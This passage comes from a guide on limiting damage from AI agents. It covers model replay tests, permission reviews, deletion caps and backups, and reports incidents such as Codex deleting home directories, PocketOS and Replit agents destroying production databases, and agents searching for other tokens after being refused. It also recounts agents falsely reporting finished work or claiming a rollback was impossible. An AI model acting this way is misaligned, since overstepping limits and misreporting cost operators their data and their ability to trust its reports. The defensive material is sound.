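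Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports". In the statement Willison quoted, he said the deletions most commonly happened when users gave Codex full access to the computer and ran it without a sandbox or "auto review", an automatic check that rejects high-risk actions. The model tried to point the variable `$HOME` to a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

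Sottiaux didn't list each command in the statement, but a mistake like this is easy to make. For example, an agent might set `$HOME` to a temporary folder in one command and delete `$HOME` in the next. If each command starts in a fresh shell, the change is lost before the second one runs, and `$HOME` again points to the user's own files.

That explanation doesn't cover every complaint. It-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* quotes the developer Bruno Lemos, who lost an entire production database in full-access mode. A rule about `$HOME` probably wouldn't have protected that database. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports Joey Kudish's account of a model that completed its task correctly and then began a cleanup. It also notes that nobody had confirmed a single flaw behind the reports.

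Mass deletion in Codex did not begin with the upgrade to GPT-5.6. In the support thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a GPT-5.4 user describes asking the agent to remove unneeded files from one project. It instead went through the whole C: drive and deleted about 700 GB. Lemos, however, had never had such a loss with any earlier model. These anecdotes can't establish whether GPT-5.6 deleted files more often than GPT-5.4.

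In July, OpenAI promised new standing instructions for GPT-5.6, guidance towards safer permission modes, and further safeguards in the software around the model, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. A brief summary, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, reports that OpenAI eventually told Codex to stop reusing system variables such as `$HOME`, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletion commands, and added safety training against destructive behaviour.

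The rule about variables is narrow and still relies on the model to follow it. The stronger checks could catch other dangerous deletions, but only those they can detect. Safety training applies most broadly of the three, though nobody can inspect a model to see exactly what the training covered. The sandbox was available from the start and could have protected the home directory even if nobody had foreseen this particular mistake.

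Before these reports, OpenAI's system card had described the model's general tendency to go beyond what users intended and sometimes delete important data. The tests didn't show that the next case would involve a misdirected variable.

### Deployment simulation

OpenAI's method for finding such tendencies before release is called deployment simulation. The ChatGPT version works as follows:

1. OpenAI takes a representative sample of recent conversations with the old model, from users who allow this use of their data, and removes identifying information.
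2. It cuts each conversation just after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model checks every response for each listed kind, and the share it flags becomes the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI applies the same checks to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

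A conventional test covers only the situations its writers thought of. Replaying past conversations also covers situations nobody thought of, as long as users have already encountered them.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) draws on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Its median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses would be 15 or about 7.

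Getting the direction of change right may matter more to an operator. Williams and colleagues looked at behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Across all the behaviours they tracked, the simulation predicted the direction of such changes correctly in 84% of cases. In the 13 cases where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts, the simulation was right in 12 and the usual tests in 7.

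The simulation was less useful when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than the assumption that every rate would stay the same, and it was no better on average. Its 21-fold underestimate was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The audit would have discovered this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, so the method could detect a type of failure and still badly underestimate how often it would occur in a later model.

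Real conversations are preferable partly because models can often recognise a test and may behave better during one. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, largely because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

### What the simulation can miss

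OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Behaviour that rare can still recur regularly, because an agent can produce many messages in a single run. If each of the storage agent's runs took 50 messages, the agent would produce 25,000 a night, and a behaviour just below the limit would appear about every eight nights. Even a large simulation usually misses much rarer behaviour. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

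In a chat, the new model only has to write a response, but an agent also uses tools to delete files and call other services, and OpenAI can't let an untested model do that on live systems. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools. This simulator has access to a record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

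Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a judging model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With it, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the later test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 42%, so that simulation was somewhat easier to distinguish from real sessions.

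The choice of work to replay can reverse the conclusion about whether a new model is safer. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.6 Sol's release on ChatGPT traffic, it found no new class of misbehaviour, and the model misrepresented finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work showed more severe actions.

Outsiders can run a version of the method on public data. Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for conversations that old. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Most of the WildChat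 conversations were short and involved no tools, so they contain little that resembles an overnight file cleanup. An operator's own logs are probably a much better source.

### When a newer model is safer

Staying with the old model has risks too. It may be less resistant to prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or a tool's response. In OpenAI's tests of known prompt injection attacks through search and function calls, GPT-5.4 scored 0.70 out of 1 for resistance, while GPT-5.6 Terra, the recommended replacement, scored 0.95.

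If the storage agent opens files to judge whether anyone needs them, a document from outside the company could contain such an instruction. GPT-5.4 was easier to mislead than the new model, so keeping it out of caution would have been the riskier choice in this respect.

A model that improves in one respect can still fail severely in another, and complaints continued after GPT-5.6. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user named lasertiger reported that Codex with GPT-6 Sol did what the title describes and caused more than $10,000 in losses. (Systemd starts and manages the services on most Linux machines.) This is one person's unconfirmed account, and it can't establish how often such failures happen.

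### A replay test for a small operator

The storage company has no laboratory, but before the switch it can compare the old and new models using records of its own agent's work, which OpenAI doesn't have.

The company first needs jobs to replay. It could draw 300 at random from recent months, then separately add every job that caused an incident, ended in an error or made the agent ask for help. Only the random jobs can be used to estimate how often something goes wrong, because the company chose the others for being difficult. Each job needs a copy of the folders as they were before the agent changed them. If the company hasn't kept such copies, it can start saving them now. With a month's notice before the old model is replaced, it would have copies for about 15,500 runs at the agent's usual pace.

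Engineers then run each job ten times with each model in a sandbox. They keep the instructions, tools and reasoning setting the same and record the exact version of everything. A model's name may not identify its version, since suppliers can update a model without renaming it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, for example, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the "June Update" of GPT-5.5 Instant.

The sandbox should resemble an ordinary overnight run. Folders should keep their real names, because a path such as "safety_test_3" could reveal that it is a test. Stand-ins can replace the outside services and return recorded responses, including timeouts and refusals. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so a test in which every tool works would miss some of the most informative cases. The agent should also finish each job instead of producing a single response,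 since it may not reach the dangerous step for an hour.

Replaying old incidents is useful but not sufficient. After pausing access to a long-running model that had misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI replayed a small set of the same situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the remaining ones as low in severity. The commentary *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* objects that such replays stay tied to known incidents, and recommends varying the situation along several dimensions and recording which combinations the test covered. The company can do this on a small scale by altering some of its jobs.

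| Change to the job | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Rename a folder that the instructions tell the agent to empty | The agent empties a different folder |
| Refuse access to one folder | The agent looks for another way in |
| Leave a dummy password in an old script | The agent tries to use it |
| Ask for more free space than the unneeded files occupy | The agent deletes files that somebody uses |
| Remove the list of folders in use | The morning report doesn't mention that the list was missing |
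| Protect the legal department's files in the first instruction of a very long job | The agent deletes one of them near the end |

A program can compare the files that each model tried to delete, move or overwrite, and any credentials it used, since 6,000 logs are too many for a person to read. If the models differ in 5% of 3,000 paired runs, staff have 150 pairs to review, which takes about 12 hours at five minutes each. They should judge the actions without knowing which model took them, then check each morning report against the log. This procedure finds only changes in behaviour, so it will miss a mistake that both models make. Staff should therefore also read a few pairs in which nothing differed.

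Suppose the reviewers find two severe actions in the old model's 3,000 runs and nine in the new model's. If the models were equally dangerous, each of the 11 actions would be equally likely to come from either one. The chance that at least nine would come from the new model is (55 + 11 + 1) / 2^11, or about 3%. That is fairly strong evidence of a difference, provided the actions came from different jobs. If eight of the nine came from repeats of one job, the company has found one dangerous situation and should examine it before drawing conclusions about others.

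If the new model takes no severe action, testers should apply the rule of three to the 300 jobs rather than to the total number of runs, since repeats of one job may all have the same result. This gives an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the rate of severe actions. The test can reveal a large change for the worse, but it can't show that the agent is safe enough to run unattended.

A single severe action is still worth fixing, even if the average result is good. If the new model uses the dummy password, the company should find and remove any real passwords within the agent's reach before it considers a new instruction. It can then repeat the test with a different obstacle to check that the fix works beyond the case it observed. If the old model will soon be retired, engineers should test it first and keep the logs, because they can't run it after the cut-off date.

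## Reviewing changes to permissions

Someone can edit the storage agent's read, move and delete permissions without changing its model, instructions or scripts. The edit may take one click on an administration page and be meant to make the system safer, but it can still create a new class of failure.

### How a permission change creates new failures

Wider permissions let an existing mistake do damage in more places. The storage agent judges folders by their names, which can't harm a department whose folders it can't open. Once it can open them, the same misjudgement deletes files there too, although the agent is no more likely to misjudge than before. GPT-5.6 could delete users' home directories largely because they had given Codex full access.

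Permissions can also combine to allow something that none of them allows alone. For example, an agent that can read staff contracts and write to a folder the whole company can see can publish the contracts there. A reviewer who looks only at the new permission will miss this.

After its permissions are narrowed, a program may do only part of its work and still report success. The database system PostgreSQL lets administrators restrict which rows of a table each user can see. If a backup program can no longer see some rows, it may copy only the rest. The PostgreSQL manual page *Row Security Policies* warns that this could be disastrous and describes a setting that makes the backup's query fail with an error instead.

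An agent that loses a permission may also look for another way to get access, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when a remote job couldn't read its files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another agent that got an authentication error and searched environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Removing a narrow permission can therefore lead an agent to use a much broader one that somebody left accessible.

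A permission change can also alter the data a program receives. A program that lists folders, users or columns usually gets only the ones its account can access, so a new permission can lengthen the list and a lost one can shorten it. The same code then runs on different data. A change like this took down much of Cloudflare's network in November 2025.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

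Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and filters out attacks. One of its services scores each request on how likely it is to come from a program instead of a person. The machine-learning model behind the scores needs a list of features, which are the traits of a request that it uses. Attackers change their methods quickly, so Cloudflare rebuilds this list every five minutes with a database query and sends it to every machine in the network.

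*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains how a change to access rights introduced errors into the list. The database system spreads its tables over many machines. Users query tables in a database called `default`, which fetches the data from underlying tables in another database, `r0`. Before the change, users already had implicit access to `r0`, but a query for a table's columns returned only those in `default`.

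At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare made access to `r0` explicit so that each query could run under the account of the user who started it instead of a shared system account. Limits and access rights would then apply more precisely, and one user's bad query would be less likely to affect everyone else. The change improved security and reliability, and it worked as intended. Users now got an accurate list of everything they could access.

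The query that generated the feature list selected every column of a table called `http_requests_features` without specifying a database. This was harmless before 11:05 because only the copy in `default` was visible. After that, the query also returned the columns in `r0`, and the duplicates went into the file as extra features.

The software that read the file accepted at most 200 features, and Cloudflare was using about 60. The limit was a protective measure that kept the software from using unlimited memory and let it reserve what it needed in advance. Prince describes the file as doubling in size, which would give only about 120 features, so the published figures don't fully explain how it passed 200. When the file exceeded the limit, the loading code returned an error that the program couldn't handle. The program crashed, and visitors saw error pages instead of websites.

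Nobody seems to have decided what should happen to customers' traffic if a file exceeded the limit. Rejecting the new file and continuing to use the previous one would have kept the protection and avoided the outage.

Cloudflare was also moving customers to a new version of this software, and the older version failed differently. It returned no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked likely bots would have turned away real people. A monitor that counted error pages would have missed that failure.

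Customers' traffic began to fail between 11:20 and 11:28 (the report gives both times). An automated test detected the failures at 11:31, and people were investigating by 11:32, but they weren't confident that the file was the trigger until 13:37.

They were slow partly because the network kept recovering. Cloudflare was updating the database cluster gradually, and the query, which ran every five minutes, produced a bad file if it ran on an updated part of the cluster and a good one otherwise. If half the cluster had the update, three good files in a row would have a 1 in 8 chance, so fifteen quiet minutes would be weak evidence that the trouble was over. Internal errors don't usually come and go like this, so the engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also happened to go down, which made an attack look more likely. Eventually the whole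 cluster had the update, and every file was bad.

Updating the database gradually did little to limit the damage, because each file it produced still went to the whole network at once.

At 13:05 the engineers reduced the effects by letting two dependent services bypass the new software. At 14:24 they stopped the creation and distribution of new files, then restored an earlier file and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, but the remaining services took until 17:06 to recover. Afterwards Cloudflare began work on checking its own configuration files as strictly as files from users and adding more switches that turn a feature off everywhere.

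The 11:05 change let users do almost nothing new, since they already had the access, so a conventional review of users' new abilities would have found little. It would have been more useful to check which programs list things from this database and whether their lists would change.

### PocketOS, April 2026

At PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, an agent gained the power to delete the production database even though nobody had edited the agent's own settings. The next day, the company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

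On Friday 24 April, the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, which is a separate set-up for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the company's infrastructure provider, Railway. To do this, the agent needed an API token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes.

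The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the production data was gone. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were lost too. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

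When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. That may be true, but a language model writes its explanation after the action, and the explanation may not describe what produced the action, so the request itself is better evidence.

Railway's account is *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. He agrees with Crane that the agent found a token on disk and that the deletion took effect at once, but disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab writes that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a single workspace or a single project, and that this one had the widest scope. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

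A narrower token might not have been enough, though. Abdelwahab describes limits on where these tokens work, but none that would allow domain changes while forbidding deletion. A token restricted to PocketOS's production environment might therefore still have been able to delete the production volume.

The same permission also had different consequences depending on how it was used. A volume deleted through Railway's dashboard remained recoverable for 48 hours, but one deleted through the programming interface did not. Another customer had this problem before PocketOS. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), the customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and a Railway employee answers that the 48-hour recovery period applies only to deletions made through the dashboard.

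PocketOS got its data back. Railway kept disaster backups at another site, which the agent's request hadn't destroyed, though more than 30 hours after the deletion Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes from the time they made contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of the recovery, dated 27 April. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface.

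The delay protects volumes, but a database command can still delete the data inside them. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer reports losing bookings and financial records this way. A reply in the thread explained that the safeguards used for PocketOS didn't apply because the volume was intact. An agent that finds a database password could cause the same loss today.

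### How to compare effective permissions

An agent's effective permissions are everything it can read, change or delete, including through credentials it can find. The PocketOS agent's effective permissions grew when somebody saved a token in a file it could read, but an ordinary permissions page wouldn't show the increase. An operator can compare effective permissions by working through the following steps before and after a change.

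1. **List every identity the agent uses.** These include its own account, the accounts of the tools it calls, and any groups they belong to. Tools can have more access than the agent. In Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands, but Anthropic's documentation notes that tool servers on the same machine run with the user's full access.
2. **Record what each identity can do, by each route.** An entry should show whether somebody can undo the action. "Delete a volume, recoverable for 48 hours" and "delete a volume, permanent" belong on separate lines.
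3. **Search everything the agent can read for credentials.** By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords, and no built-in list blocks those files. For each credential, the operator should ask the service that issued it what it allows, because a label such as "domains" shows only what somebody wanted it for. If a credential opens another storage area, that area needs a search too. The search ends when a round finds nothing new.
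4. **List temporary grants and find out what ends them.** An expiry date that the system enforces will end a grant. A note in someone's calendar might not.
5. **List remembered approvals.** When a Claude Code user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, the program normally saves a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same code repository. Anthropic's documentation explains that the command `/permissions` shows all such rules and the file each one comes from. An approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends.
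6. **Compare the two lists.** Each difference is something the agent gained, something it lost, or something that now appears in its data or has vanished from it. Somebody who knows the work should decide what to do about each one.

Saved approval rules deserve particular suspicion. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, so many of these rules probably reflect impatience more than judgement. If a command fails inside the sandbox and the agent retries it outside, a saved rule that matches the command also approves the retry, unless the user has turned such retries off. When a user switches to auto mode, in which a second model reviews risky actions, Claude Code drops the broadest rules, such as permission to run any Python script, but Anthropic acknowledges that its list of rules to drop is bound to be incomplete.

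### Giving the storage agent a second team's folders

In this invented example, the company wants its agent to tidy the design team's 900 folders as well, so an administrator adds the agent's account to the design team's user group. The comparison might look like this.

| Effective permission | Before | After | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the design team's folders | No | Yes | Keep |
| Move the design team's files into quarantine | No | Yes | Keep, but use a separate quarantine folder |
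| Delete the design team's files permanently | No | Yes, as a member of the group | Remove |
| Change templates that the whole company uses | No | Yes, as a member of the group | Remove |
| Publish pages on the company's website | No | Yes, with a password in a design script | Replace the password and store it elsewhere |
| See folders called "Templates" | One | Two | Make the script use fixed identifiers |
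| Read the legal department's archive | Yes, through a temporary grant from March | Yes | End the grant |

The company wanted two new permissions and got five. It could avoid most of the extra permissions by giving the agent a separate account that can only read and quarantine files in the 900 folders. That takes longer to set up than adding an account to a group, which is probably why administrators often use the group.

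The quarantine entry is easy to overlook because nobody changed the quarantine folder. But everyone on the first team can open that folder to recover files, so if the agent moves a design contract there, people who shouldn't see the contract will be able to.

The two "Templates" folders could cause a small-scale version of Cloudflare's mistake. To check whether a folder is in use, the agent's script queries the storage provider by folder name for the date it was last opened. That query used to return one result and now returns two. If the script reads only the first, it may apply the date from the other team's abandoned folder to the design team's busy one.

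Limits need checking too. The design team adds 900 entries to the list of folders in use, bringing it from 2,300 to 3,200. Suppose an engineer once limited the script to 3,000 entries to save memory. If the script stops when the list is too long and deletes nothing, the company loses one night of tidying. If it keeps only the first 3,000 entries, 200 folders in daily use will look unused.

The legal archive is in the table even though the agent's access to it didn't change. An automatic comparison that prints only differences would leave it out, so somebody should occasionally read the whole list.

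The agent's earlier clean runs are also weak evidence about how it will handle the new folders, where designers may name the current version of a logo something like "final_old_v2". If a fifth of the 500 nightly runs work on design folders, six clean nights include only 600 such runs. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1 failure in 200 runs, compared with 1 in 1,000 for six nights of runs on familiar folders. The company would need 30 clean nights to reach the same bound for the design folders.

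### Testing added and removed permissions

A permission test has to run from the agent's own account and in the way the agent normally works. Anthropic notes that a command the user types at Claude Code's shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so the user has to ask the agent to run the test command. In PostgreSQL, superusers always bypass row restrictions and a table's owner normally does, so an administrator who tests a restriction from one of these accounts will wrongly conclude that the restriction doesn't work.

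A test of an added permission should include actions just inside and just outside the new boundary. PostgreSQL's manual does this with an example user, Alice, who may change some of her own details but nobody else's. She gets an error when she tries to delete records, but when she tries to rename the administrator, she gets only a message that the command updated zero rows. A script that checks for errors but ignores the row count would record the attempted rename as a success.

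The storage company can plant three test files. The agent should be able to quarantine the one in a design folder, but it should be refused when it tries to quarantine the one in the shared templates. The third file, which belongs to a department the agent doesn't work with, shouldn't appear in its listings.

Removing a permission looks safer than granting one, so it gets less testing. Before the company ends the agent's access to the legal archive, it should have the agent read a test file there, then repeat the attempt after the change. Without a successful first read, a later failure might only mean that somebody mistyped the path.

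Next, engineers should try the agent's other routes to the same file, such as its other tools, any credentials it can access, and sessions that were already open when the permission ended. Blocking one route often leaves others. In Claude Code, a sandbox setting that stops shell commands from reading a file doesn't stop the built-in tool for reading files.

The engineers should also run complete jobs on copied folders to see how the agent behaves without the permission. They can use the nightly comparison of folder counts to find jobs the agent left partly done without reporting it. As in the replay test for a new model, if the agent looks for another password, the company has to remove any real passwords the agent can reach before the change goes live.

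Finally, someone has to decide what the agent should do when an action is refused overnight and nobody is there to respond. Claude Code's auto mode prompts the agent to look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, it stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the process if there is no user interface. The reviewing model isn't a dependable barrier against an agent looking for a way round it. In Anthropic's test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, it let 17% through, and with so few cases the true share could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. A simpler rule is probably better for the storage agent. After one refusal, it should leave the folder alone, list it in the morning report and go on to the next.

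The company should repeat the refusal test the day after any temporary grant is due to end, since the grant may still be working.

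## Limiting what an unforeseen failure can destroy

Reviews of fixes, updates, models and permissions depend on somebody asking the right question, so the storage agent may still fail tonight in a way nobody asked about. A limit on the damage a run can do doesn't depend on anyone predicting the failure. If the storage system prevents a run from removing more than 500 files, that limit holds whether the failure comes from a misread folder name, a bad update or some other cause.

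A limit on losses also makes the failure rate matter less. Showing that the agent fails less than once in 120,000 runs would take almost two years of running without a failure, but the limit holds even if every run fails.

Somebody still has to predict the kind of loss, because a cap on deletions doesn't stop the agent from publishing a contract. If the agent's own script enforces the cap, the fault that causes the deletions may also disable the cap. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, suggests asking what damage an agent could do with its tools and permissions, and whether anyone could undo each damaging action.

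### Separate credentials and sandboxes

Separate credentials give the agent an account that no person or other program uses. The storage agent's account could move files into quarantine but not empty it. A small program with its own account would delete quarantined files once they are old enough. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) recommends treating agents as privileged identities, which means controlling their accounts as strictly as an administrator's. A separate account also lets the company shut the agent out without stopping the nightly backup. It doesn't prevent mistakes within the agent's permitted work, and it offers little protection if the agent can find a password that grants more access, as the PocketOS agent did.

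OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the default sandbox for Codex on a user's own computer, which allows edits only in the current workspace and blocks network access. A failure can still damage files in that workspace, which usually contains the work the user cares about most that day.

This gap is most of the problem for the storage agent, because the agent works directly in the company's live folders. The company could give it a read-only copy and have it list proposed deletions, which a separate deletion service then carries out. Damage inside the agent's sandbox would not affect live files. The agent could still list the wrong files, so the deletion service needs its own limits.

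### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of founder Jason Lemkin, of the software-business community SaaStr, who had spent nine days building an app with the agent. Fortune reported that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. SaaStr counted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles in the database, and says the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a file of standing instructions also told the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first.

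All of these protections were instructions. According to SaaStr, Replit had no way to enforce a true freeze at the time, and a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database quotes Lemkin saying that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted about it. The app used one database for both development and live data, so the agent could write to the live data while building the app. If Replit had withdrawn that access during the freeze, the same destructive command would have failed with an error message.

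Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was automatically separating the two databases "to prevent this categorically", The Stack reported. Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. It gave the agent access to Replit's documentation, which might have prevented the false claim that a rollback was impossible. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

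According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and can read it only through a copy. This restriction would have prevented the deletion regardless of how the agent interpreted its instructions.

The agent can still affect live data indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit copies the agent's structural changes to the development database, such as added or removed columns, into the production database. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval. But if a column has only been renamed and the user doesn't confirm this, the user will lose the data in it. The separation also took a long time to reach every app. Some older apps that users had copied from one another kept sharing a database until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026, nearly eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

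### Caps for each run and for the whole night

Suppose most of the storage agent's runs delete a few files, the largest legitimate run on record deleted 400, and all runs together delete about 4,000 on an ordinary night. (These numbers are invented, like the others for this company.) The company sets a cap of 500 deletions per run.

At 50 files a minute, the 500-file cap stops a faulty run after ten minutes instead of eight hours, so the worst single-run loss falls from 24,000 files to 500. At the old failure rate, the expected loss falls from 4,800 files a night to 100, the same as with a supervisor who reacts in ten minutes. The cap also works when an agent is too fast for any supervisor to stop in time. An agent as fast as the one that deleted 48,000 files would reach the cap in about a second.

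A cap on each run gives much less protection when many runs fail together. If the storage provider sends an incomplete list of folders in use, all 500 runs that night will rely on it. Each could delete 500 files without exceeding its cap, for a total of 250,000. The company therefore adds a total cap of 6,000 deletions a night, 50% above the usual number. Twelve runs that reach their own caps would use it up. The total cap also limits the damage from faults too small to reach the per-run cap, such as 30 wrong deletions in every run.

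| Limits in place | Worst loss from one run | Worst loss if all 500 runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24,000 files | 12 million files, or every file the agent can reach |
| 500 deletions per run | 500 files | 250,000 files |
| 500 per run and 6,000 per night | 500 files | 6,000 files |
| Both caps and a 30-day delay | 500 files, recoverable for 30 days | 6,000 files, recoverable for 30 days |

These figures depend on how the deletion service counts. It has to count files, not commands, because an agent can delete a folder of 10,000 files with one command. It also has to keep the count itself. If each run kept its own count and lost it in a crash, a run that restarted ten times could delete 500 files after every restart. And the service has to check the total before every deletion. If runs checked it only when they started, 500 of them might all start while the total was still zero.

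Once the agent reaches the total cap, a person should have to lift it. If the cap reset each night, a fault could delete 18,000 files over a three-night weekend.

Caps do little to prevent a small but serious loss, such as the deletion of one payroll file. They also don't stop slow damage. If a system ordinarily deletes 4,000 files a night and a fault adds 1,000 wrong deletions, the total of 5,000 stays below the cap, but the fault destroys 30,000 files in a month.

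A spending cap can stop an agent that keeps repeating a paid request. A loop that costs $2 a minute will cost $960 in eight hours, but a $20 cap would stop it after ten minutes. The payment system itself has to reject the next request, and it needs current spending data to do that. If the data arrives six hours late, the loop will cost another $720 before the cap takes effect.

### Delaying permanent deletion

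With a 30-day delay, the agent's deletions only move files into quarantine, and the caps apply to those moves. Someone can then reverse most mistaken deletions. If the log records where each file came from, one person might restore the 500 files from a faulty run in 15 minutes.

If staff notice 95% of wrongly removed files within the 30 days, a capped faulty run permanently destroys 25 files instead of 500. At the old failure rate, the average loss is five files a night, compared with 4,800 before the company added any limits.

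The 95% is plausible for files that people use regularly. But if accountants open a folder once a year, they have only about an 8% chance of needing it in any particular 30 days. A year's delay would protect that folder much better, but the company would have to store more data. If the agent removes 200 GB a night, a 30-day quarantine holds 6,000 GB and costs $120 a month at two cents per gigabyte, while a one-year quarantine holds 73,000 GB and costs $1,460 a month. The company could keep the 30-day delay for most files and use a longer one for finance and legal records.

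The delay before permanent deletion has to cover every way of deleting a file, and it has to cover backups too. After the PocketOS deletion, the company's infrastructure provider also began delaying the deletion of backups, according to Good Morning America. A delay doesn't protect a file that the agent overwrites, because the old contents never enter quarantine.

### Version history and backups

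Version history keeps a file's earlier contents whenever somebody changes or deletes it, so overwritten work can be recovered. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of old lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that the agent deleted a year of constitutional law notes and the current syllabus, and that Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service.

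Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes the recovery of Professor Baude's files to Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't reach. A synchronised copy alone might not have saved them, since synchronisation normally copies deletions too. Cross also notes that it isn't public which Claude model was involved or how it accessed the files. The cause of the deletion is therefore unclear, but Baude could recover his notes without knowing it.

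The developer who lost 48,000 files had a version history too, but it was on the same computer and disappeared with them. A service that limits how many versions it keeps can also discard the good ones. If it keeps the last 100 versions of a file and a faulty agent saves a damaged one every minute, the last good version will be gone in under two hours.

A backup is a separate copy that helps only if it works when needed. In October 2026, weeks before the premiere, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relayed a newspaper's account that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. However, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4 investigated and found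 human error, with no AI involved. TV4's finding probably deserves more weight than the newspaper's sources, so the case is poor evidence about how agents behave.

TV4's loss of an edited season is still good evidence about backups. The channel's programme director blamed a failed backup, and a working one would have restored the edit whether a person or a program had deleted it. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but the premiere moved to 2027. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) put the lost work at hundreds of days.

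A backup can stop working months before anyone notices, because nobody opens the copies until something goes wrong. The storage company could restore 100 random files each month and compare them with the originals. If 10% of the files were missing from the backup, the chance that all 100 would restore correctly would be about 1 in 40,000. If only 1% were missing, the chance would be 37%, so the test would detect a large loss quickly but could easily miss a small one.

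The agent should hold no credentials for the backup system. A separate program can read the live files and copy them to storage that prevents anyone, including administrators, from changing or deleting a copy before a set date. If the backup finishes at 1 a.m. and the agent destroys all the live files as soon as it starts at 3 a.m., the company would lose at most two hours of changes. A backup cannot undo the leak of a file or repair damage that began before the oldest copy.

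### Leaving irreversible steps until last

Vanlightly describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and its move commands destroyed the files one by one. The agent then checked the old folder, found it empty and reported that this stage was complete.

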